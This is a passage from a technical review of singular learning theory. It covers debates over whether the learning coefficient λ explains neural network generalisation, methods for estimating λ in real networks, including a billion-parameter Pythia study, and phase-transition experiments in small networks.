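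An ordinary polynomial is a regular model, so one could object that singular learning theory isn't about it. To meet this objection, Skalse builds a singular model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. The only training point is (1, 1). Both the constant function 1 and the function x⁴ pass through it, and most people would call the constant simpler. But Skalse says that many more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around x⁴, so x⁴ has the lower λ and the learner will be biased towards the more complicated function.

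The example doesn't work if taken literally. If the data cover enough inputs to tell the functions apart, the rules for sums and products give λ = 5/2 for both functions, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whether or not its true value is zero. Only the multiplicities differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. In the free energy formula, this difference gives a factor of (log n)⁴, which for large n produces a much weaker preference than a power of n would.

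Raising a parameter to a power can fix the problem with products of parameters, as in the two-parameter model f(x) = a³ + bx. If the true function is the constant 1, the function is sensitive to both parameters in the ordinary way, and λ is 1. If the true function is x, the best value of a is zero, where a³ barely changes with a, and λ is only 2/3. So x counts as simpler than 1 in this model. Other powers could make this difference larger or reverse it.

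So Skalse's general argument stands. The functions a Bayesian learner favours before it has seen much data depend on its prior and on its map from parameters to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, including maps that favour absurd functions, so they cannot by themselves explain why neural networks do well. The low error they guarantee is relative to the learner's own implicit prior. Skalse calls this "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because we learn little from it unless we also believe that the implicit prior suits real problems.

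He prefers another explanation. He argues that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes a function f with probability very roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. He adds that SGD behaves much like picking at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. Together, these would mean that training usually finds a simple function. He thinks low λ probably does correlate with simplicity in neural networks, but if one has to assume this, he sees no further need for the theory's mathematics.

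### What the replies establish

In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré objects to the claim that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the map, since λ depends on the data source, the prior and the map. He argues that the polynomial model gives odd results because its map is odd, and that λ reflects this. Foré is right about the definition, and Skalse himself says that a function has no λ apart from an architecture. But the objection does not address the main point, which is that although one can calculate λ for any architecture and data source, the theorems do not establish in advance that it will be small.

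Murfet conceded more. He thought that people who discuss the puzzle of generalisation treat two questions as one. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, given that classical penalties such as the BIC count parameters. He thought the theory came close to answering this, pending work on finite data, SGD and relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks in particular, out of all overparameterised models, generalise well on the data people care about. He wrote that the known results were far from answering this. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

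Murfet still saw some progress on the harder question. If training resembles drawing a setting from the posterior, Watanabe's formula for a single draw applies, and the question becomes why natural data give networks a low best achievable loss, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation ν. Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial, but thought that studying the map directly would lead to an answer sooner.

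They also agreed that enthusiasts had oversold the theory. Murfet had met people at the 2023 Berkeley meeting who believed it had solved the second question, and he called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair. The published summary of Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* contains the same overstatement, opening with the claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalise. Murfet saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training, which Skalse had also named as areas where it might help.

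Hoogland suspected that the polynomial example was pathological. Its symmetries are the same at every parameter setting, because one can always double one factor of a product and halve another. Neural networks also have symmetries that exist only at some settings. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends, and each hidden unit supplies one bend. When the pieces on either side of a bend line up, the bend disappears, and its unit can slide along the straight stretch without changing the function. A function with fewer bends leaves more units free to slide. Hoogland expected something similar to hold for algorithms in general, with loops and conditional statements each affecting the geometry of the loss in their own way. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but repeated that it depends on how the functions are parameterised.

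The exact coefficients known for shallow networks support Hoogland's position. In tanh networks, λ falls sharply when the true function needs few units. This ties λ to one kind of simplicity, the size of the smallest network that can represent the function. That partly answers Skalse if small networks describe the world well, but this is an empirical claim that no theorem about singularities can establish.

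Another commenter pointed out that Skalse's alternative has a similar gap. Suppose a function fills one part in 2^k of parameter space. One can then describe it by describing the architecture and using about k more bits to locate the region. So if the architecture has a short description, no complex function can fill much of the space. This argument also applies to polynomials. It limits the volume of complex functions but doesn't guarantee that simple and useful ones get a large share. Neural networks must be special because of which simple functions fill a large share of their parameter space, and neither Skalse's argument nor λ explains that.

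Another dispute concerns the limit of infinite data. Skalse argues that classical learning theory already covers that limit, because with enough examples, any finite-capacity learner that minimises its training error will come close to the best function it can express. That is true, but the number of examples required is of the order of d/ε², where d measures capacity and ε is the tolerated error. For d = 500,000 and an error of one percentage point, that is about five billion examples. λ can be much smaller than such worst-case measures because it depends on the actual data source. But λ is itself defined by a limit. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warns that with finite data the approximation error can be very large, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. He also objects that the formula applies only if the singularity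 is exact, while a real loss may only come close to having one.

Kinks in the loss can also cause problems. For example, u²v² and min(|u|, |v|) are zero on the same cross, but the band of good settings around it is widest near the centre for u²v² and equally wide all along the arms for min(|u|, |v|). In the second case, the posterior would not concentrate at the centre. Skalse uses an example of this type to question whether the posterior of a ReLU network gathers at the most singular points. Murfet's reply to such concerns was that we need experiments to find out how far the limit is useful.

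### From λ to program length

λ would say more about the world if one could tie it to a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on the architecture. Kolmogorov complexity is the usual candidate, because switching to another programming language changes it by at most the length of a translator. Hoogland offered what he called a wild conjecture, that the values of λ in two different model classes should agree up to a similar correction. As he wrote it down, Skalse noted, the statement was trivially true, since λ has a maximum and a minimum within each class.

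Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, take a more concrete approach and define λ for programs. Programs are discrete, so they can't normally be changed by a tiny amount. To allow such changes, Murfet and Troiani let the computer make random errors when it reads a program's code. The computer is close to a universal Turing machine, an idealised device that reads the code of another machine from a tape and simulates it. Each time it reads an entry of the code, it may read a wrong symbol, with a probability specific to that entry. These error probabilities are the parameters, and an ordinary program is a point where they are all zero. The data are inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a program that answers correctly on every input is a minimum of the loss.

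Murfet and Troiani then relate the shape of the loss near such a program to the errors that change its answer. For each entry i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of entry i makes the answer wrong. They prove that, for a polynomial with the same local geometry as the loss, the second derivatives at the program are twice the averages of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x) over inputs. If the program never uses entry i, then gᵢ is zero and the loss is flat in that direction. If entries i and j belong to separate branches of the program, there is no input for which the answer depends on both, so the average is zero and the branches form separate blocks in the matrix of second derivatives. The matrix is invertible only if every entry influences the answer in its own independent way. They claim that typical programs are far from this and give examples, including a machine that checks whether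 a string contains the letter A.

Error-correcting programs are the clearest case. Suppose a program stores one crucial bit in three places and takes a majority vote, so that a wrong answer needs at least two errors. If each of the three error probabilities is at most s, the probability of a wrong answer is of order s², and the loss is of order s⁴. All settings with s below about ε^(1/4) then have a loss below about ε, and they fill a volume of order ε^(3/4), so λ is at most 3/4. If the three entries had mattered independently, λ would have been 3/2. With a majority vote over k copies, where k is odd, the same reasoning shows that λ is at most k/(k + 1), which is below 1 however large k is.

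λ therefore doesn't measure the length of a program. Length does give an upper bound, because unused entries add nothing to λ, but a long program can have a low λ if it is robust. Two programs that compute exactly the same function can also have different values of λ, and then a Bayesian learner with enough data will prefer one of them, although no test of their outputs could distinguish them. What it prefers is robustness to misreading, which overlaps with brevity only in part.

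These theorems are about Turing machines with a fixed set of symbols and states, running for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs. They don't cover neural networks. Skalse's objection also still partly applies, because Murfet and Troiani chose a parameterisation too when they decided that the noise would affect the reading of the code.

Lucius Bushnaq started instead from algorithmic information theory, the theory of program length. Its ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which does Bayesian updating over all programs. One version gives equal prior weight to every program of a fixed length, such as 100 bits. If 20 bits are enough to compute some function, the other 80 can be anything, so at least one program in 2²⁰ computes it, compared with only about one in 2⁶⁰ for a function that needs 60 bits. Functions with short programs therefore get more prior weight, much as functions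 with unused parameters fill more of a network's parameter space.

Bushnaq (2025), in *Proof idea*, sketched an argument that Bayesian learning on transformers is a form of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, memory and running time. Murfet objected that the comparison fails for λ. With a countable set of programs, the prior weight of the right program sets a limit on the learner's total error that stays fixed however much data arrives. Program length matters only because the chosen prior depends on it, or favours short programs through padding. With continuous parameters, the prior again affects only a bounded term, but the leading term in the error is λ log n, which grows with the amount of data, n. So encoding programs in a network's weights does not by itself make λ equivalent to program length.

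Bushnaq's finished version, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), no longer claims an equivalence. It proves a bound on prediction error that, unlike Watanabe's, holds when the training and test inputs come from different sources. Pick any setting w* of the network and any tolerance ε. Let C(ε) be the number of bits needed to locate, within the prior, the settings whose log probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Then, for a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior,

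expected total loss on n examples ≤ expected total loss of w* + n · ε + C(ε)

The short proof considers only the settings close to w* and counts how much prior weight they have. Leaving out the other settings can only make the learner look worse. If one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the prior lies within 0.001 bits of w*, the learner's total loss over 100,000 examples is at most 200 bits more than that of w*, or 0.002 bits per example. The bound holds however and whenever the inputs change, provided the process that produces labels from them stays the same.

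This is weaker than it sounds as a guarantee for a deployed model. The learner in the theorem keeps updating on the correct labels after the inputs change, but a frozen network does not. The bound also limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. Giving the right answer a probability of one in a thousand adds a loss of about 10 bits, so a bound of 200 bits allows about 20 such mistakes, all of which could come immediately after the change.

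C(ε) resembles the logarithm of the volume that defines λ, but it requires closeness on every input, whereas λ depends on average error over the training source. Suppose a classifier has seen only animals outdoors, and some of its parameters affect only indoor pictures. Those parameters add to C(ε), because they change the network's behaviour indoors, but they add nothing to λ, because the training data don't constrain them. Bushnaq leaves open whether C(ε) grows like a coefficient times log(1/ε), as the corresponding quantity does for λ, and whether anyone could estimate it in practice. If C(ε) does grow this way, the new coefficient can't be smaller than λ, and the gap between them would interest anyone worried about how networks behave in new situations.

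The bound also applies to Skalse's polynomials, since Bushnaq requires only some map from parameters to functions. Any explanation of what sets neural networks apart would have to come from two conjectures at the end of the post. The first is that a computer with limited memory and time can imitate Bayesian learning on a given network, with an added penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true. The second is the converse, that the network can imitate the computer with a fixed added penalty, which would mean that simple programs get a fair share of parameter space. He expects this to fail for many architectures and could not prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

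The obstacle is that storing a short program in a large network requires switching off the spare neurons, which still restricts their weights. A ReLU neuron stays off if its bias is negative enough, but its other weights can vary only while they remain too small to overcome the bias. Each spare neuron therefore restricts the parameters a little, and short programs lose some of the advantage that padding gives them on a Turing machine. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* avoids this obstacle by changing what the transformer minimises. It proves that there are training objectives for transformers whose minimiser compresses any data set optimally, up to an additive constant, as the limits on the model's resources grow. Such an objective has a preference for short descriptions built in, whereas Bushnaq's converse conjecture concerns whether ordinary parameter space already contains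 that preference.

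## Estimating the coefficient in real networks

Researchers estimate λ by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises, because nobody can resolve a language model's singularities by hand. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, developed this idea into a method that runs on large networks and is now standard. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that in a billion-parameter language model, the perturbations can end up far outside the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

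### From free energy to average loss

Let w* be the weights of a trained network. The free energy of a small region around w* is n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n plus smaller terms, where Lₙ is the average loss on the n training examples. Subtracting the first term from the free energy and dividing by log n would give an estimate of λ, but calculating the free energy requires an integral over as many dimensions as the network has weights, which nobody can compute directly.

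Lau and colleagues get around the integral with a result of Watanabe's. Weight each setting by exp(−nβLₙ(w)) instead of exp(−nLₙ(w)), with β = 1/log n. Averaged over this flatter posterior, n·Lₙ has the same two leading terms as the free energy. Physicists call β an inverse temperature. With 100,000 examples it is about 0.087, so the data count as if there were only about 8,700 of them. Rearranging gives an estimator of the local learning coefficient (LLC):

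λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

The volume law explains why this works. Suppose the settings with an excess loss below ε fill a volume proportional to ε^λ. The volume where the excess loss is about ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the posterior weights it by exp(−nβε). The average excess loss under this weighting is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ.

A multiplicity m above 1 distorts the estimate slightly. For the cross u²v², where λ is 1/2 and m is 2, a perfect sampler with 100,000 examples would return about 0.41. The choice of training set also adds noise on the order of √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 0.4 for λ = 5 and a million examples. These errors usually matter little in a network whose λ is in the thousands.

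### A spring around the trained weights

The average should cover only the neighbourhood of w*, and samplers have trouble with hard walls. Lau and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from w*, like the energy of a spring. They sample w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

where γ is the strength of the spring.

A loss with a single parameter is enough to see what the spring does. Let the loss be ½hw², with its minimum at w* = 0 and a curvature of h. The sampling distribution is then normal with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and the average excess loss is h/2 times this variance, so

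λ̂ = ½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

Without a spring this is 1/2, the correct value for any one-parameter bowl, however steep or shallow. A spring lowers it, and lowers it most when the bowl is shallow. With 100,000 examples, the estimates are:

| Curvature h | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 0.001 | 0.448 | 0.040 |
| 0.00001 | 0.040 | 0.0004 |

For a quadratic loss with many parameters, the estimate adds up a contribution from each direction. Directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ) each contribute about one half, and those with curvature far below it contribute almost nothing. The true λ includes one half for every direction with any curvature, however small.

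*Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that in the exact theory, a larger ball around w* can never have a higher LLC, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest one found inside it. Loosening the spring also enlarges the neighbourhood, but in a bowl it raises the estimate. So when an estimate changes with γ, the change need not reflect anything about singularities. The usual rule of thumb, given in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), is to make the neighbourhood large enough to capture the minimum but small enough to leave out other minima nearby. Lau and colleagues conjecture that for suitable γ the spring gives the same coefficient as a ball with hard walls. They have not proved this or worked out which values of γ are suitable.

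### Drawing the samples

To draw samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

(η/2) · [γ(w* − w) − nβ · gradient of the loss] + noise

Here η is the step size, the gradient comes from a small random batch of examples, and the noise has variance η in every coordinate. The noise pushes the weights outwards, while the spring and the loss pull them back. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step.

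For their largest tests, Lau and colleagues set γ to 1, took 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ and averaged the loss over only the last tenth of the run. They found that the step size was the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate comes out too low, while if it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run diverge. The loss should rise and then level off. If it keeps drifting upward, even slowly, the estimate may still be much too low. As a further check, they calculate how often a more exact sampler would have accepted the same steps, and recommend an acceptance rate of 0.9 to 0.95.

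The spring has almost no effect in a run like this, undoing only about 0.05 percent of a weight's displacement over 50,000 steps. In a direction where the loss is flat, the noise spreads a weight by about √(η × number of steps), or 0.03, and only the length of the run limits the spread.

### One component, or one kind of data

The estimator also works on parts of a network. For a weight-refined LLC, the sampler changes only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, which a transformer uses to move information from one position in a text to another. For a data-refined LLC, the researcher replaces the training loss with the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two refinements.

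The values for separate components don't necessarily add up to the value for the whole, as two small examples from Ji and colleagues show. If the loss is (u + v)², then λ is 1/2 for u alone, for v alone and for both together, because the data constrain only their sum. If the output is instead a + b − ab and the trained values are a = b = 1, changing either parameter alone doesn't affect the output, so both separate coefficients are zero. Changing both does affect it, and the points of minimum loss form a cross, with a joint λ of 1/2. A component with a low weight-refined LLC may therefore be unimportant, or another component may be able to do the same job.

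With a data-refined LLC, the trained weights are usually not at a minimum of the chosen loss. For example, a language model is trained to minimise its loss on a broad mixture of text, and different weights would do better on code alone. The sampler can then drift to a lower loss than it started with, which makes the estimate negative. In the one-parameter bowl with h = 1, 100,000 examples and a negligible spring, starting at a distance b from the minimum changes the estimate to ½ − nβb²/2. This is negative when b exceeds 0.011.

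The same thing happens with the ordinary training loss if training stopped short of a minimum. Lau and colleagues report negative estimates and discuss several remedies. Smaller steps or shorter runs may explore too little, while a stronger spring can outweigh the loss, so that the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. They recommend a weak spring, with γ between 1 and 10, and smaller steps in longer runs. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far the predictions move from the model's original predictions instead of from the correct answers. By this measure, w* is an exact minimum whatever the data.

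### Tests against known values

Exact values of λ are useful for checking estimates, as Kurumadani notes. The largest networks with known exact values are the deep linear networks that Aoyagi analysed. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 of these, with about a thousand to about 100 million parameters, and used each one to generate its own training data. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's exact formula across this range, both at the weights that had generated the data and at weights that SGD had found. Some further runs failed because the sampler diverged.

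This is the best evidence that the method can work at scale, but deep linear networks are an easy case. Relatively finite variance holds automatically because each network produced its own data, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether it holds for real data. They also developed their advice on sampler settings largely from these networks, because no other realistic model had a known coefficient.

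The comparison is also mismatched, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all perfect settings, while Lau and colleagues sampled around one perfect setting chosen at random. They expected the two values to be close but did not know that they would be. In the earlier example of two 10 × 10 matrices and a true function of zero, the formula gives 37.5. But at a setting where A is zero and B is invertible, the LLC is 50, because all 100 entries of A have to stay near zero. A perfect estimator at that setting would give a value a third higher than the formula's.

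Nobody knows the true LLC values for nonlinear networks trained on real data, so Lau and colleagues compared estimates instead. They trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on test images, although the training loss fell to zero in most runs. The researchers kept the sampler settings fixed within each comparison and removed the rare negative or divergent estimates by hand.

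The pattern fits the theory's link between a low λ and good generalisation, but curvature could explain part of it. With a high learning rate, SGD overshoots in steep regions and cannot settle there, so it ends up where the loss is less curved. By the formula for the bowl, lower curvature can reduce the estimate even without a singularity.

### Measuring the volume itself

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), by Scherlis and Belrose, drops the limit in the definition of λ and estimates the volume of settings that meet a fixed standard. Like Ji and colleagues, they can measure the change in the network's predictions instead of the loss, so they don't need a spring to study a network far from a minimum. They also report that a small number of samples gives a reasonable estimate, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle.

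The volume includes information that λ leaves out. Suppose two bowls have 1,000 parameters each, one with a curvature of 1 in every direction and the other with a curvature of 100. Both have λ = 500, but at any given threshold the first has 10^1000 times the volume of the second. In the free energy, this difference belongs to the bounded term that the asymptotic formulas ignore. It is about 2,300, a third of the λ log n term, which is about 6,900 for a million examples.

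On the other hand, a smooth, reversible change of coordinates can change a volume but not λ. For example, rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit can change the measured volume even when the function stays the same. This is a clear theoretical advantage for λ, but the estimator loses some of it because the spring and the noise act equally on every coordinate, so their effect depends on the units used to measure the weights.

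### A comparison with a known mechanism

Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, have made the most detailed check so far of what such estimates measure in a pretrained language model. They studied Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, whose developers released 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved during training. Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP, a small feedforward network, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues wanted to know whether the components that matter most for a task are also the ones whose weights the task constrains most.

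To answer this, they needed a task whose mechanism they could identify without any geometry, so they chose bracket matching. The model reads a string of nested brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. There are four types of bracket, and the finished model's top prediction is correct at about 60 percent of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86 percent of the time.

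They found the mechanism by switching off each component in turn and then restoring components to a damaged model until most of its ability returned. With further tests they assigned roles to 26 components in five stages. The early stages encode the brackets and track which ones are open, and the later stages look up the bracket that needs closing and write the answer. To check this on new strings, they removed the part of the early components' signal that encodes the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61 to 15 percent, while removing random parts of the same size left it near 60.

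### How far the samples travel

Ji and colleagues then tested SGLD on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, for 24 cases with two runs each. They used the standard settings of a software library that Timaeus maintains, with γ = 100 and nβ = 636. The typical weight moved by three times its own size, or by seven times with a larger step. None of the 48 runs ended inside the region they had defined, where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. The estimate was negative in nearly all cases. Its median at the smaller step size was −172, because the sampler had in effect begun to train the model on brackets.

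At the weaker settings they had used to survey all components and checkpoints, the samples failed in a different way. The loss of the full model at the last checkpoint rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 it would get by guessing at random among all the tokens in its vocabulary. When they removed the loss from the sampler and left only the noise and the spring, the model's loss rose to 11.6, so the shape of the loss had only a small influence on where the samples went.

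These runs had only 160 steps, far fewer than the runs of Lau and colleagues, but longer runs would not have kept the weights closer to their starting point. In flat directions, the noise spreads the weights until the spring stops them. A spring of strength 100 allows a spread of 0.1 per weight, and the runs with the smaller step had reached only about 0.04. Holding the samples in the region would require a strength of about 700,000. Ji and colleagues found that the loss then has almost no influence on the samples, which just reproduce the spring's normal distribution.

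### Inside the region, the estimate is curvature

They therefore gave up on SGLD for their main measurements and instead moved the weights of one component at a time by small random amounts, checking that the predictions stayed nearly the same. For each displacement, they compared the actual change in the predictions with the change expected from the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix describes only the curvature at w*, so any difference between the two must come from something beyond curvature.

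For displacements of 2.5 percent of a typical weight, the average loss matched the Fisher prediction to within 0.04 percent. At a much higher nβ, where the estimate should come closer to λ, curvature typically accounted for all but 0.03 percent of the estimate.

This leaves the soft count of curved directions, which does not level off in Pythia-1B. The model's curvatures range smoothly from large to tiny, so raising nβ or loosening the spring keeps adding directions to the count. The count roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase over part of the range and grew even faster beyond it. A count that levelled off would give a value for λ. Without one, the reported number depends on the settings at least as much as on the model.

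The small size of the region partly explains this result, because every smooth loss looks quadratic close enough to its minimum. But Ji and colleagues defined the region by how much the predictions change, and displacements of 20 percent of a typical weight often fell inside it. Even at that distance, the part beyond curvature was only about 2.4 percent. The more serious limitation is that λ is defined by a limit in which the flattest directions decide the outcome, and small random displacements provide almost no information about those directions. Pythia-1B may therefore still have singularities, but at settings that keep the model intact, an LLC estimate contains very little that one couldn't get from the Fisher matrix.

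### Does the geometry find the mechanism?

The geometry did carry some information about the mechanism. Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, with its causal effect, or how much switching the component off changes the predictions. Changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next tended to go together, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after correcting for the loss, the size of the weights and the stage of training. A second, independent batch of bracket strings gave similar results.

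Most of this agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. The correlation between each component's Fisher trace and the median causal effect over all components was 0.50, almost as high as the correlation with the component's own effect. With the effect of another randomly chosen component, it was 0.26. The Fisher trace therefore indicates when the model as a whole is changing, but is much less informative about which component is responsible.

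Ji and colleagues mixed weights from different checkpoints and found that a component's own weights accounted for only about a fifth of the changes in its trace. The rest came from earlier layers, which supply its input, and later layers, which use its output. Any weight-refined LLC can therefore rise during training even if the component itself has learned nothing new.

Two other measures were more specific to each component. The first was the curvature along the direction that scales the component's output up or down. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the causal effect, which is hardly surprising, since switching a component off scales its output to zero. The second, the soft count at high nβ, tracked causal changes fairly well outside the bracket mechanism, with a correlation of 0.47, but barely at all within it, at 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a component of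 the mechanism grows more influential along directions that the data already constrain, so its count stays the same.

At the last checkpoint they also ranked all 144 components by an LLC estimate, using a more careful sampler than SGLD. This ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by causal effect on the artificial strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The natural-text figure rests on only 177 scored positions, against almost 5,500 for the artificial strings, and nobody had identified a mechanism for natural text. Changing the units, so that all weights received the same absolute disturbance instead of one proportional to their typical size, raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. In the original units, the LLC ranking was nearly identical to the ranking by Fisher trace (correlation 0.997).

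### What follows for earlier estimates

If the sampled weights no longer give a working model, all the samples have roughly the same high loss, and the estimate is little more than a constant minus the loss at w*. In the weak-settings survey by Ji and colleagues, the estimate for the full model had a correlation of 0.99 with its negative loss over training. A rising LLC curve from such a sampler could simply be the loss curve upside down. The match was much looser later in training, so this doesn't fully explain how the estimate changes.

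Estimates from samples that stray far can still be useful as an empirical signal. In the same survey, the estimates for single components rose along with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket (correlation 0.46 after corrections), while none of the measurements inside the region tracked this ability. But changes between neighbouring checkpoints were almost uncorrelated (0.02), so the signal doesn't show precisely when the ability forms. The estimates aren't λ, which may not matter for detecting that something changed in training but is a serious problem for using them in Watanabe's formula for prediction error.

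The results bear most directly on estimates in models of similar size. Researchers have applied LLC estimates and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Those estimates may have used other settings, data and components, and Ji and colleagues did not repeat them. They also did not test the much smaller transformers in which researchers have used the LLC to mark stages of learning. Because they studied one model and one artificial task, it remains unclear whether samplers stray as far in those networks, or whether curvature explains as much of the estimate for richer abilities. The loss of the sampled models and the distance their weights moved would help researchers judge any particular estimate, and the sampler already produces both.

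## Controlled experiments in small networks

As the amount of data grows, a Bayesian posterior should move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in networks trained with SGD. They have mostly used small networks, where they know which solutions are available and can sometimes calculate λ instead of estimating it by sampling.

A dynamical transition is the SGD counterpart of a Bayesian phase transition. The training run stays near one solution for a while, so the loss plateaus, and then it moves to another solution. Watanabe's theorems describe only Bayesian phase transitions.

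A rising λ during training is only weak evidence that SGD is biased toward simpler solutions. SGD reduces the loss by design, so if a network's more accurate solutions also have a higher λ, then λ will rise with or without such a bias. We learn more when training bypasses a solution with a lower loss, or when two solutions have the same loss.

### Polygons in an 18-parameter network

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that has to squeeze six numbers into two and then recover all six. It computes

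f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. In each example, only one of the six inputs is nonzero, with a size drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each input has its own column of W, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane.

Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points, which are parameter settings where the gradient of the loss is zero and SGD slows down. In the 6-gon, six arrows of equal length point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth input. A variant called 5⁺ differs only in that the network outputs the sixth input's average value, 1/12, instead of zero.

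| Solution | Average squared error | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5⁺ | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Two of the λ values can be found by counting directions. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the output, which leaves 17 directions that can matter. The 6-gon fixes all of them, so λ is 17/2. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can vary as long as the sixth output stays at zero. This frees three more parameters, so λ is 14/2.

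To observe the Bayesian transition, Chen and colleagues sampled the whole posterior for ten data sets at each n, using a sampler better suited to this than SGLD, and sorted the samples by their number of corners. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the 600 they had calculated from the free energy. The close match depends partly on the smaller terms in that calculation. Loss and λ alone would put the crossing near 450 with the errors in the table, or near 1,000 if those errors are halved, as their probability model implies. Still, the theory got the two phases, their order and the rough sample size right.

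Chen and colleagues ran SGD on 1,000 training examples for up to 5,000 passes. Some runs started near a 4-gon, which made plateaus at a high loss more likely, and another 400 started from posterior samples for n = 100. The plateaus matched the losses of known critical points, and every kind of transition they listed led to a lower loss and a higher estimated LLC. One sequence went from a 4-gon to the 5-gon and then to 5⁺.

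However, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which is the posterior's main transition. The trade-off between loss and λ doesn't explain why SGD would stop at 5⁺, since the 6-gon has the same λ and a lower loss. They point out that two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. This doesn't affect the posterior, but SGD has to cross the space between them. The move might also just be rare.

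They therefore proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that when SGD moves from one phase to another, the posterior also makes that move at some sample size n. Their analysis supported this for all the transitions they listed except two, where it was inconclusive. Their LLC estimates during training were rough, and some were negative, so they relied only on the order of the values. The theorems also require the loss to be analytic, but it has kinks at the 4-gons and isn't analytic there.

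The staircases have another possible explanation, which doesn't involve a posterior. In deep linear networks, gradient descent can pass through a series of saddle points, which are critical points from which the loss still falls in some direction. The network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Abbe and others have found a similar progression in some nonlinear networks. Chen and colleagues discuss this work and suggest that singular learning theory may provide the general principle behind it.

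### Regression tasks that a transformer can memorise

The next experiment tested whether varying the training data changed the order of solutions. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of 16 regression examples. Each example consists of eight random numbers and an answer, which is their weighted sum plus noise. The weights, called the task, stay the same within a sequence, and the transformer must infer them from earlier examples.

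Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. A transformer can solve the problem in a general or a specialised way. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard method that assumes only that tasks come from a normal distribution and also works on new tasks. The specialised solution compares the examples with each of the M training tasks and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better. At the noise level used, each extra unit of squared error divides a task's weight by about 55, so a few examples usually rule out most of the training tasks. Ridge regression needs about eight examples to estimate the eight regression weights.

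For any finite M, the specialised solution has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a larger set of tasks drawn from a normal distribution resembles that distribution more closely.

For each M, Carroll and colleagues trained a single two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters, always from the same initial weights. Each run took 150,000 steps and used about 154 million sequences. They measured the loss on new tasks throughout training, since a low value indicates the general solution.

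| Training tasks M | Course of training | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | straight to the specialised solution | 40 |
| 16 | towards the general solution, then to the specialised one | 2,570 |
| 128 | the same, but later | 14,700 |
| 256 | ends between the two | 29,700 |
| 512 | to the general solution, where it stays | 34,400 |

Researchers outside Timaeus had already discovered both main effects. Raventós and others found that transformers keep the general solution when trained on more than a certain number of tasks, and Panwar and others noticed that this solution can appear and then fade.

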